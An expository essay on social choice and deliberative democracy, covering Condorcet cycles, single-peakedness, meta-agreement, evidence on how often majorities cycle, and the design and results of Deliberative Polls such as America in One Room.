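
| What the group means by fairness | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness to religious parents | public funding | private schools | ban |
| Fairness between rich and poor children | ban | public funding | private schools |
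| Fairness to taxpayers who don't share the faith | private schools | ban | public funding |

The second group puts private schools last because only richer families can afford the fees. Public funding beats private schools, private schools beat a ban, and a ban beats public funding. These people agree, in the ordinary sense, on what the dispute is about, but their vote still cycles.

The third step treats anyone whose preferences are still not single-peaked as irrational. But nobody can tell whether the first two steps succeeded until people rank the options. Someone whose ranking isn't single-peaked may have meant something different by the agreed words. Calling that person irrational would hide the disagreement that the ranking revealed.

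Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement can be harder to reach than substantive agreement, because people can support the same policy for unrelated reasons. For example, different kinds of feminists and liberals have backed gender quotas in the name of equality while disagreeing about what an equal society would look like. Ottonelli and Porello also think meta-agreement leaves little room for pluralism, which they take to include different ways of understanding the world as well as different choices. If everyone has to describe a dispute as a contest between the same two values, people with a distinct view end up somewhere in the middle, as if they only wanted a compromise.

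This is a good argument against requiring perfect meta-agreement, but a weaker one against requiring partial meta-agreement. If majority preferences are likely to be consistent when about three quarters of people fit a common ordering, a few participants with their own idea of fairness will do little harm. The complaint about pluralism is harder to answer, because those few still have to argue on terms that others chose.

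### Preferences with two peaks

A chapter in *Advances in Collective Decision Making*, edited by Kurz, Maaser and Mayer (2023), raises a different doubt about the third step. In its example, friends making sandwiches agree that the only question is whether the filling should be sweet or sour. Jam lies at one end, pickles at the other, and jam with pickles in between. Many people would eat either one alone but not the mixture, so their preferences have two peaks.

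The usual defence is that people who rank the sweet-and-sour sandwich last must be using another dimension, such as how conventional the sandwich is. The chapter instead treats meta-agreement as agreement on which reasons count. The friends have agreed to consider only sweetness and sourness, but not how good the two are together, so someone can respect the agreement and still put the mixture last. This objection seems right when the middle option combines two things that go badly together, but it is less of a threat when the options differ only in degree, as tax rates do.

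However, two-peaked preferences do not always produce a cycle. In the tram example, suppose nobody's favourite is the single short line, so everyone ranks either the full network or no trams first. Unless these two options tie, a majority ranks one of them first, and that option beats both others whether people rank the short line second or last.

The tram vote satisfies Sen's weaker condition, value restriction, because nobody ranks the short line first. Single-peaked profiles satisfy it because the middle option of any three is never last. For three options to form a cycle, each must be somebody's first choice, somebody else's second and somebody else's last.

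### Disputes with several dimensions

Many disputes don't reduce to one dimension. The councillors whose packages of buses and swimming pools formed a cycle, for example, were disagreeing about two things.

The problem is general, as Barbaro and Kurella (2025) explain in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when there are several dimensions, a Condorcet winner requires people's favourite positions to balance around a central point, which is very unlikely in a large electorate. Suppose five voters' favourite positions are arranged like the five pips on a die, and each voter wants a policy as close to their own position as possible. The middle voter's favourite beats every rival, because any move takes the policy further from the middle voter and at least two of the corner voters. But if one corner voter's position shifts slightly towards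 a neighbouring corner, three of the corner voters are on the same side of the centre. All three would gain from a small move in their direction, so the centre loses by three votes to two.

In 1979 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that without such a balance, a cycle can cover the whole range of policies. In principle, whoever controls the agenda could then lead the group from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

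These results concern choices from a continuous range of policies. A group choosing among four or five proposals may avoid the problem, because value restriction can hold even when people compare proposals on several dimensions. In the earlier example, nobody ranked nuclear power between gas and wind, even though people could have judged nuclear power on accidents and waste, and gas and wind on price.

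### Agreeing that other views are legitimate

A wider idea than meta-agreement asks for no common dimension at all. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call it meta-consensus and divide it into three kinds:

| Kind of meta-consensus | What people may still dispute | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Which values should come first | The disputed values are legitimate. |
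| Epistemic | What a policy would do | The disputed beliefs are credible and relevant. |
| Preference | Which option is best | Which options are acceptable, or how to structure the choice between them. |

Their example of the normative kind is a series of meetings on AIDS policy in Colorado. The 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist insisted that AIDS was a public health issue, while the Christians held that it was entirely a moral one. Neither side adopted the other's view of the dispute, but they agreed in writing that prevention should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They also consented to a set of measures that included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay people, although each side still objected to one of these two.

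Both sides kept their own understanding of the issue, so Ottonelli and Porello's objection largely doesn't apply to this agreement. But Black's theorem no longer helps, because people can accept an opponent's values as legitimate without ordering the options along a shared dimension. The Colorado group negotiated a package that everyone could accept. If it had voted on several packages, mutual recognition would not have ruled out a cycle.

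Preference meta-consensus bears more directly on cycles. A citizens' jury of twelve considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. It had five options, from sealing the road to closing it, which one could order by how much access they allowed. The jurors came to think that any open road would keep exposing new areas to development, so that the real choice was between closure and everything else. Majority voting between two options cannot cycle. (In this case it hardly mattered, since seven of the jurors finished with closure as their first choice, and an option with a majority of first places beats every rival anyway.)

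Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that people can reach a meta-consensus in bad ways, such as when political leaders attach popular or unpopular symbols to the options. Before Australia voted on becoming a republic, monarchists joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in attacking the proposal as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this campaign had already led people to order the options from elitist to non-elitist. In a Deliberative Poll on the issue, the main dimension along which people ordered the options changed to republican versus monarchist, but their preferences were no more structured than before.

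They therefore want participants, not an observer, to discover the dimension. They would also exclude factual claims that rest only on research by interested parties. These precautions are sensible, but somebody must decide which claims to exclude, and that person gains some of the influence over the outcome that the precautions were meant to remove.

### How often do majorities cycle?

Mackie rejects the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that voting without deliberation has a serious problem. His criticism implies that the deliberative reply concedes too much to Riker. If voting makes sense only after deliberation, ordinary elections, in which most people deliberate very little, remain as arbitrary as Riker said. Mackie instead challenges Riker's premise. He examined about two dozen published claims that a real vote had involved a cycle, found that almost none survived scrutiny,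 and concluded that "there is little problem for deliberation to remedy."

Cycles came to look common partly because theorists for many years estimated their frequency by assuming an "impartial culture", in which each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce cycles, or 5.6%. The figure rises to nearly 9% in a very large electorate, and further with more options.

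The assumption treats voters as if they choose at random. If a million people choose between coal and gas this way, the winning margin will usually be around a thousand votes, and luck will decide which option wins. If 51% of them have some reason to prefer gas, the margin will be about 20,000 and luck will hardly matter. Real voters have reasons for their choices, and they share many of those reasons because they live in the same world and want many of the same things.

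Mackie says that any departure from an impartial culture makes cycles less likely as the number of voters grows. That is too strong. An electorate drawn from three equal blocs like those in the original power-source vote would also depart from it, and would nearly always cycle. But a departure has to take roughly that form to cause trouble, as one can see by letting opposite rankings cancel out. Here are 100 voters choosing a power source, with some support for every possible ranking:

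| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coal, gas, wind | 25 | wind, gas, coal | 20 | 5 for coal, gas, wind |
| gas, wind, coal | 22 | coal, wind, gas | 8 | 14 for gas, wind, coal |
| gas, coal, wind | 18 | wind, coal, gas | 7 | 11 for gas, coal, wind |

Two people with opposite rankings cancel each other out in every head-to-head vote, so only the rankings left over after cancelling affect which option wins. Here, none of the leftover rankings puts gas last, so they satisfy value restriction even though the full electorate does not. Gas beats coal by 60 to 40 and wind by 65 to 35. A cycle can occur only if the leftover rankings match Condorcet's pattern or its mirror image, and no one ranking has more voters than the other two combined.

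The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues called this condition net value restriction. Mackie reports that they looked for cycles in three German and four American national election surveys and found none, although every possible ranking had some supporters.

Larger studies have since reached much the same result. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, and turned voters' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. They found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

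Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, used the rankings that people actually submitted. Their collections of ranked ballots, set beside the survey data, give these counts:

| Source of rankings | Number of votes | Share without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of national elections (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 0.4% before weighting |
| American elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 0.4% |
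| Scottish council elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 1.3% |
| Australian elections (Todd and Volić) | 328 | none |
| Online polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 26.4% |

Both American exceptions were close. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates. The other exception was the Oakland election, where one candidate in the cycle beat another by only 46 votes.

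Cycles can be rare even where politics has more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella found that people's ratings had two underlying dimensions in 34% of the elections and three in 49%. Strict single-peakedness and value restriction rarely hold in such large samples, because almost every ranking has some supporters. But preferences still followed ideology closely enough that parties in the centre were less often people's last choice.

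This evidence strongly supports Mackie on mass elections, but it has limits. It covers only the parties and candidates that stood for election, so it cannot show whether McKelvey's cycles exist among policy packages that nobody put to a vote. The national surveys also took place just after election campaigns, so they cannot show whether public debate makes preferences orderly. Mackie considers the objection that it does, and replies that a common world and a common human nature might explain the order equally well.

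The third limit is that deliberating groups are often small, and their options may be unfamiliar. The online polls are the closest match to such groups in the table. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 voters and nine options. Some of the polls without one were probably ties, which are common in small groups, so 26.4% is too high an estimate of how often a cycle prevented a winner. The figure is still less reassuring than those for public elections.

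### Could cycles help democracy?

The American political scientist Nicholas Miller (not David Miller) argued in 1983 that cycles may be good for democracy. In a pluralist society, people belong to many overlapping groups. Opponents on religion may be allies at work, and a person who loses on one issue may win on the next. Political scientists had long thought that this made people more willing to accept defeat. Nicholas Miller added that such a society contains many different rankings, which makes cycles likely. In a cycle, some majority always prefers another policy to the winning one, so the losers can hope to reverse their defeat on the same issue, which would help keep the political system stable.

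Mackie replies to Nicholas Miller that if cycles can carry policy anywhere, a small minority may occasionally win, but most people could detest the result, which would hardly make them more loyal. Nicholas Miller himself thought that voters who plan ahead would keep outcomes near the centre. He argued this using the "uncovered set", which leaves out any option if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. Later estimates suggest that this set shrinks almost to a point when there are many voters and most have moderate views. If outcomes stay that close to the centre, an extreme minority gains almost nothing from the cycle. Even without cycles, losers can win later because people change their minds, and overlapping memberships still have their other benefits. Cycles are also so rare in the election counts that they can't do much to reconcile losing parties to defeat.

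### The case for deliberation if cycles are rare

Mackie supports deliberation. He thinks its essential value is that people give one another reasons, and that any narrowing of disagreement is a by-product. A law binds even those who voted against it, and they cannot learn from a vote count why they should accept it. In his view, deliberation would be just as necessary if it left everyone's rankings unchanged. This justifies deliberation more securely than the claim that it prevents cycles, because it does not depend on how often cycles occur. It also means that a rise in single-peakedness is not the main test of whether a discussion went well.

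Deliberation could still help a group choose a voting rule, as David Miller also proposed. Mackie holds that the usual rules tend to agree when applied to real preferences, and Barbaro and Kurella found that the Borda count chose the Condorcet winner in about 93% of elections. But the Condorcet winner actually won only 78% of the presidential contests. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won although survey data indicate that he would have lost to each of his main rivals head to head. In practice, a group is more likely to fail to elect an existing Condorcet winner than to have none, and it can avoid that failure by discussing the voting rule before the options.

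## How does a Deliberative Poll work, and how far can its results be trusted?

To find out whether deliberation changes people in the ways Dryzek and List described, someone has to question them before and after they deliberate, as the organisers of a Deliberative Poll do. The American political scientist James Fishkin came up with the method in 1988 to improve opinion polls, not to test theories about voting.

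### An informed opinion poll

Conventional polls often record opinions that people have barely thought about. Fishkin attributes this to "rational ignorance": one voter among millions will almost never decide an election, so few people have a reason to study pension rules. In a discussion among a dozen people, each voice matters more, and someone else has already collected the information.

Fishkin wants to find out what the public would think if everyone had the chance to deliberate, whereas an ordinary poll records only what people think beforehand. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, gives an example from Britain in January 2010. Support for full disclosure of politicians' and civil servants' communications with lobbyists fell from 89% of participants before deliberation to 59% afterwards.

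The 59% is an estimate of what the British public would think after the same discussion, which the rest of Britain never had. Fishkin and Mansbridge acknowledge that such an estimate depends heavily on how well the participants represent the population and how good the conditions for discussion are.

### The procedure

Organisers begin with a random sample, usually of 200 to 500 people. On a yes-or-no question, a simple random sample of 500 will usually come within about four percentage points of the population, while a group of 24, the size of a large citizens' jury, can easily be 20 points out. Organisers often stratify the sample, selecting people so that groups such as regions or age groups appear in the right proportions. They also pay participants, so that the event doesn't attract only people who enjoy politics.

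The people in the sample fill in a questionnaire before they see any material. They then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee with differing views has checked for accuracy and balance. At the event, organisers assign them at random to small groups, where they meet people they might never talk to at home. A moderator tries to get everyone talking and to cover the arguments in the briefing, but must not give an opinion, call for a show of hands or even correct a false statement. Each group also agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another. Before leaving, everyone fills in the same questionnaire again confidentially.

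Opinions can change over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a scandal in the news. Better designs therefore include a control group, a separate sample of people who answer both questionnaires but don't deliberate. If support for a policy rises by 20 points among participants and by 5 among controls, the organisers attribute the other 15 points to deliberation.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* why Deliberative Polls bring people together for a weekend instead of just posting them the briefing, which would be much cheaper. When researchers tested the parts of earlier polls separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

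### Why there is no vote

Participants in a Deliberative Poll record their opinions in a confidential questionnaire rather than voting on the issues as a group or writing a joint statement. Fishkin and colleagues want to study individual opinions free from pressure to conform. Someone who seemed to agree with the group all weekend can still disagree in the questionnaire. If the participants do reach a consensus, their answers will show it.

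A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer than a Deliberative Poll and ends with recommendations. In *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, the journalist James Traub describes the one that President Emmanuel Macron convened after the "yellow vest" protests in France. Its 150 randomly selected members met seven times in 2019 and 2020 and sent Macron 149 proposals for cutting carbon emissions. Participants in a Deliberative Poll could not have drafted such proposals, because they only rate ones that other people have written. But members of an assembly have to agree on a common text, and some may support a recommendation because they are tired or don't want to let the group down. According to Traub, Fishkin regards the citizens' assembly as a "debilitated version" of his own method.

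A Deliberative Poll doesn't end in a group decision, so whoever reads the results has to decide how to aggregate them. If 65% of participants support a carbon tax and 60% support stricter rules for cars, these figures don't show which of the two a majority would choose if it could have only one. Analysts can turn ratings into rankings, as Barbaro and Kurella did with election surveys, but they still have to choose a rule for aggregating the rankings. Researchers have also used participants' rankings to measure whether deliberation brings preferences closer to single-peakedness.

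### From Manchester to automated moderators

The first Deliberative Poll took place in Manchester in 1994, when a sample of British voters discussed crime. In the United States, 466 people attended the National Issues Convention in 1996, and Texas electricity companies commissioned eight polls over the next two years. Participants in the Texas polls strongly supported more wind power. Traub cites a later study which found that the companies became more committed to renewable energy because of what they had heard. Texas now produces more wind power than any other American state, though its windy climate may also help explain this.

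Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, which Fishkin directs, counts more than 150 Deliberative Polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In one, held in 2009, people from all 27 countries then in the European Union deliberated in 21 languages. In 2017, Mongolia's parliament passed a law requiring a Deliberative Poll before the government considers a constitutional amendment.

Flights, hotels and trained moderators make these events expensive. In 2018 a Stanford team began building a video platform on which groups of 8 to 15 people run their own discussions with help from software. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works. Participants join a queue to speak, and the software limits the length of each turn. It privately prompts people who have been quiet, sometimes by suggesting an argument from the briefing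 that the group has neglected. The software doesn't check facts or summarise the discussion. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025.

Gelauff and colleagues report two experiments that compared online discussion with meeting in person. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator in person, to meet with one by video, or to use the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. Results were mostly similar in the Nepal experiment, where participants on the platform used only audio. The Stanford team has not managed to reproduce online the friendliness that develops over meals and coffee. Attendance is also less reliable online, and some people have no quiet room or struggle with the technology.

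### America in One Room

The best-known recent Deliberative Poll met in a Dallas hotel from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters and a control group of 844. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The participants discussed each subject in groups of about 13 and then questioned experts on it. They also held town-hall discussions with presidential candidates, according to *America in One Room*, from Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy.

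Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that divided the parties sharply. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and majorities of the two parties were on opposite sides. The average ratings for six of the 26 give an idea of how people moved:

| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
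|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
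| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

These are large changes for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the newborn bonds fell from 62% to 21%. The control group barely moved. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, but the gap grew slightly on the Green New Deal. Usually one party moved more than the other, with Republicans shifting more on immigration and Democrats on expensive economic programmes.

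Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards each other on all 26 proposals, and on every proposal they moved significantly more than controls with extreme opinions, who had the same room to move. The comparison matters because some of this movement could happen without deliberation. Someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, and someone who chose 10 hastily may well choose 8 when asked again.

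Participants also warmed toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. People who began with the most extreme policy views generally warmed the most. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that these people had the least serious contact with the other side beforehand.

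### Ten months later

Most of the changes in opinion did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The averages were as follows:

| Subject | Before the weekend | After the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
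| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Once Fishkin and colleagues allowed for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear, even on health care, which otherwise looks like an exception. Norman Bradburn, who helped to run the project, told Traub that participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had survived, but the follow-up study, which he co-wrote, reports that those feelings had reverted in much the same way.

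The claim that some effect did last rests on voting intentions. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. Biden's lead in the control group was under 4 points. The weekend in Dallas can't explain the whole difference, because the two groups already differed before it. The participants included slightly more Democrats and fewer Republicans, and their average policy score was 0.33 points more liberal than that of the controls, which is more than the 0.27 points it moved over the weekend.

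Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the control group to estimate how people with given backgrounds and opinions were likely to vote, then predicting the participants' votes. The predictions were close for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those with moderate, slightly liberal scores. In a separate analysis, they traced about two percentage points of Biden's support to the shift in policy views over the weekend, or about five to six points among the moderates. Participants were also following the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Ten months later, they were better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, although they had been no better when they left Dallas.

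Fishkin and colleagues call this a "civic awakening". The evidence for it is much less secure than the evidence for immediate changes of opinion, because it depends on statistical adjustments for differences between two groups that were not randomly assigned.

A Deliberative Poll may not need lasting effects. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government consulting the public wants to know what people think when the arguments are fresh, before they go home to their usual news and friends. By that standard, the poll had served its purpose by Sunday afternoon. Lasting effects matter more for Fishkin's 2025 book, *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, which Political Science Now's *Author Meets Critics* summarises as an argument that deliberation could reduce extreme partisanship if it were frequent and widespread enough. The Dallas results suggest that it would have to be frequent.

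### South Korea's reactors

Nobody in power had promised to act on the results from Dallas, but in South Korea in 2017, President Moon Jae-in authorised a Deliberative Poll and agreed in advance to accept its outcome. Moon had campaigned against nuclear power and had to decide whether to finish two reactors at Shin-Kori. Some politicians and political scientists worried that the subject was too technical for ordinary citizens.

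The participants favoured finishing the two reactors but wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power over time. President Moon accepted both conclusions. It is usually hard to tell whether a consultation influenced a government or only matched what it already planned to do. This one probably did influence the government, since Moon had campaigned against nuclear power but let construction of the two reactors continue.

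### Who turns up

People invited at random can decline, so the participants in a poll may not be a random sample. For an online poll on democratic reform in June 2023, NORC contacted 30,000 people, and about 40% said they would consider taking part. The organisers placed 706 people in discussion groups. NORC left out many of the others to balance the sample, but everyone who took part had been willing to spend time talking about voting systems. Traub watched one group of about twelve and noticed that it was rather old and white.

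The organisers in Dallas worked hard on this problem, even helping people arrange childcare and time off work, but participants were still better educated than controls. The share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants, and the share with a university degree was 6 points higher. But the participants do not seem to have been unusually open-minded or well informed. The two groups gave almost identical answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly, and they did about equally well on five of seven questions of general political knowledge.

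Researchers can rule out willingness to attend as the explanation for the changes by comparing groups of people who have all agreed to deliberate. In a Norwegian study that Gelauff and colleagues describe, two such groups deliberated on different topics and each served as the other's control, so they differed only in what they discussed. This design tests whether deliberation changes the people who come, but not whether it would have changed the people who stayed at home in the same way, as Fishkin's claim about the whole public requires. Weighting the results by age or education helps only if people who refuse respond to arguments in the same way as similar people who accept.

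### Who writes the briefing

Participants in a Deliberative Poll cannot choose the options, so the people who write the questionnaire and the briefing have a good deal of power. In Dallas the organisers took most of the subjects from a survey of what the public wanted the candidates to discuss, and the proposals from presidential candidates of both parties and other policymakers. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants moved to the left on four subjects and to the right on the economy, which does not look like the effect of a briefing slanted towards one party.

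These precautions deal with open bias better than with framing. A briefing can give equal space to both sides of every proposal and still leave out the one most people would have preferred. It can also present immigration mainly as an economic question or mainly as one about families, with accurate arguments on both sides either way. The choice of experts matters too. At the 2023 poll, one spoke in favour of proportional representation, a reform he had long championed, and a participant complained to Traub that he had wanted "teaching, not preaching".

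Reading the briefing changes few opinions by itself, but this is only partly reassuring, because moderators use the briefing as the agenda for the discussion. A better test would be to have two teams with different outlooks each write a balanced briefing, and randomly assign one to each small group. If opinions ended up the same with both briefings, the organisers could be more confident about what an informed public would think. If they did not, Deliberative Polling would have a problem like the one Riker saw in voting. He argued that different voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and here the public's considered opinions would depend on which fair briefing people used.

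### Confident speakers

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton argue that "inequality is always in the room". People with more education or status may find it easier to speak in front of strangers, and others may defer to them. In the group that Traub watched, about half a dozen people did most of the talking, while several stayed silent for long stretches.

If the more privileged members of a group got their way, the group would tend to move towards those members' initial opinions. The records of 21 Deliberative Polls in Britain, the United States and elsewhere provide a good test of this, because they cover 372 small groups and 2,601 group-issue pairs. Groups moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time. On average, the more and less privileged members moved towards each other.

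This is fairly strong evidence against one kind of domination, but it would not detect domination by a persuasive bully who was poor, and it does not show that everyone had a fair hearing. Alice Siu, who works with Fishkin, has also found much less distortion than critics expect, but Fishkin and Mansbridge noted in 2017 that nobody had systematically compared the effects of inequality under different designs.

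### Group polarization

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) raised a different worry. After a discussion, a group tends to hold a more extreme version of the view it already leaned towards, an effect he calls group polarization. If most people in a group favour stricter gun laws, its members will hear more arguments for such laws than against them. They will also want to be on good terms with the majority, and will hesitate to mention facts that don't fit its view. A group can therefore become more extreme without learning anything that would justify the change.

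The design of Deliberative Polls should weaken both effects. The briefing and the experts supply arguments that a group might not have thought of, and the questionnaire is confidential, so nobody has to reveal a final opinion. In the 21 polls, groups moved towards the nearer extreme only 45% of the time. Their opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually by very little. These results partly answer Elster, who distrusted agreement because people drift towards the majority.

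Much of this evidence comes from people who run Deliberative Polls, but others have obtained similar results. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied a large deliberation whose participants were randomly assigned to small groups, and found that opinions did not change as Sunstein predicted. Sunstein has accepted that the design of Deliberative Polls may lead people to converge on the middle.

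The results of America in One Room are less simple than Fishkin and colleagues suggest. They say that deliberation reduced polarization, meaning that the two parties' averages moved closer together, but Sunstein's definition of polarization concerns the group as a whole. The average for the whole sample started slightly on the liberal side of the scale on all five subjects, and on four of them it became more extreme, moving further from the midpoint. On immigration, for example, it went from 4.34 to 3.17.

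This doesn't prove that social pressure was at work, because people who lean towards a conclusion will also move further towards it when they hear good arguments for it. The figures show only that Republicans and Democrats can converge without the group as a whole becoming more moderate.

### Should informed opinion count for more?

Even a perfect Deliberative Poll would show a government only what people would think under conditions most of them have never experienced. In the British example, a member of parliament who followed the 59% of participants who supported disclosure after the weekend would have a much weaker mandate for it than the 89% gave beforehand. It is not obvious that informed opinion should prevail, particularly when the subject is how closely voters can watch their politicians.

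Fishkin usually makes modest claims for the Deliberative Poll, which he designed to send a signal to parliaments, not to replace them. Fishkin and Mansbridge say that none of the contributors to their collection wanted randomly selected groups to replace competitive elections. One of those contributors, the philosopher Cristina Lafont, argues that people who were not invited haven't heard the arguments, so it is unclear why the participants' change of mind should matter to them. She has since defended her position against critics in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*.

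Lafont's problem is worse for Deliberative Polls because participants do not issue a group statement. Mackie argued that people who lose a vote cannot learn from a vote count why they should accept the result, and the same is true of a Deliberative Poll's table of percentages. A citizens' assembly can at least publish its reasons. Organisers of Deliberative Polls often broadcast the discussions, which helps, but viewers still have to guess which arguments changed participants' minds.

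A further difficulty is that most of the change in participants' views on immigration had faded by the follow-up survey in July 2020. A government that had adopted their September 2019 views would by then have been out of step with the same people. Fishkin and colleagues would answer that the September opinions were better considered, and that a bitter election campaign had weakened them. That may be right, but participants had also had ten months to think, and some may have discovered objections that nobody raised in Dallas.

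Ireland used informed opinion to help put a question on the ballot and actual public opinion to decide it. In 2012 the government set up a convention of 100 people, two thirds of them randomly selected citizens and the rest politicians. After 79% of its members endorsed putting same-sex marriage on the ballot, the government came under pressure to hold a referendum. In 2015 the whole electorate voted to allow same-sex marriage.

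## Do preferences become more orderly in real Deliberative Polls?

Dryzek and List's argument concerns choices among three or more options, unlike the yes-or-no question in the Irish referendum. Testing it requires asking people to rank the same options before and after they deliberate, but many Deliberative Polls, including the one in Dallas, only ask them to rate separate proposals. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) was the first study of whether deliberation brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. It used nine polls that did collect rankings, covering thirteen issues.

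### Calculating S

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* notes that PrefLib, a widely used library of real preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of strict rankings. List and colleagues measured how close each group came to single-peakedness with S = m/n, where n is the size of the group and m is the largest number of members whose rankings are single-peaked along the same ordering of the options.

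Suppose ten residents of the town rank its power sources:

| Ranking | Residents |
|---|---|
| coal, gas, wind | 4 |
| wind, gas, coal | 3 |
| gas, wind, coal | 2 |
| wind, coal, gas | 1 |

With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. One of the ten residents ranks gas last, four rank wind last and five rank coal last. The best line therefore has gas in the middle. It fits nine rankings, compared with six if wind is in the middle and five if coal is, so S is 9/10.

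If everyone ranks the k options without ties, the minimum of S is 2^(k−1)/k!. In a single-peaked ranking on a given line, the last choice must lie at one of the line's two ends. Once that option is removed, the next-to-last choice must lie at one of the two new ends, and so on. There are two possibilities at each of k − 1 steps, so 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit the line. By symmetry, each ranking fits the same fraction of the possible lines. On average, a line therefore fits that fraction of the group, whatever the members' rankings, and the best line fits at least as many. The minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. Condorcet's cycle with three equal blocs has an S of 2/3, the minimum for three options.

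A high S makes a cycle unlikely but doesn't rule it out. List and colleagues generated a million random profiles with three options and found that a Condorcet winner was more likely to exist the higher S was. In Mackie's example, however, the preferences of 99 voters cycle because of a single person. Only that person ranks the option z last, so the cycle occurs even though S is 98/99.

### Thirteen issues

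Texas electricity companies ran six of the nine polls, which asked participants to rank four ways of meeting demand, including conservation, new wind or solar plants, and new fossil fuel plants. Three of these polls also asked participants to rank broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. A British poll in 1996 covered changes to the monarchy, and an Australian one in 1999 covered the choice of head of state. In the last poll, in 2002, people from the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed the local airport and whether the towns should share some of their property-tax revenue.

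List and colleagues expected deliberation to make less difference on salient issues, meaning those that had already received a lot of public attention, because people would have talked about them before. The results broadly fit:

| Issues | Number | Mean S before | Mean change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low salience (Texas electricity policies, New Haven revenue sharing) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate salience (Texas electricity goals) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
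| Low and moderate salience together | 10 | 0.433 | +0.134 |
| High salience (Australian head of state, British monarchy, New Haven airport) | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |
| All issues | 13 | 0.506 | +0.101 |

S rose on all ten of the less salient issues. The largest increase was on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803. The four options there had a fairly obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. About half the participants had rankings that fitted this order before the weekend, and four fifths did afterwards. Most of the other less salient issues had no natural order, but S still rose on them by a smaller amount.

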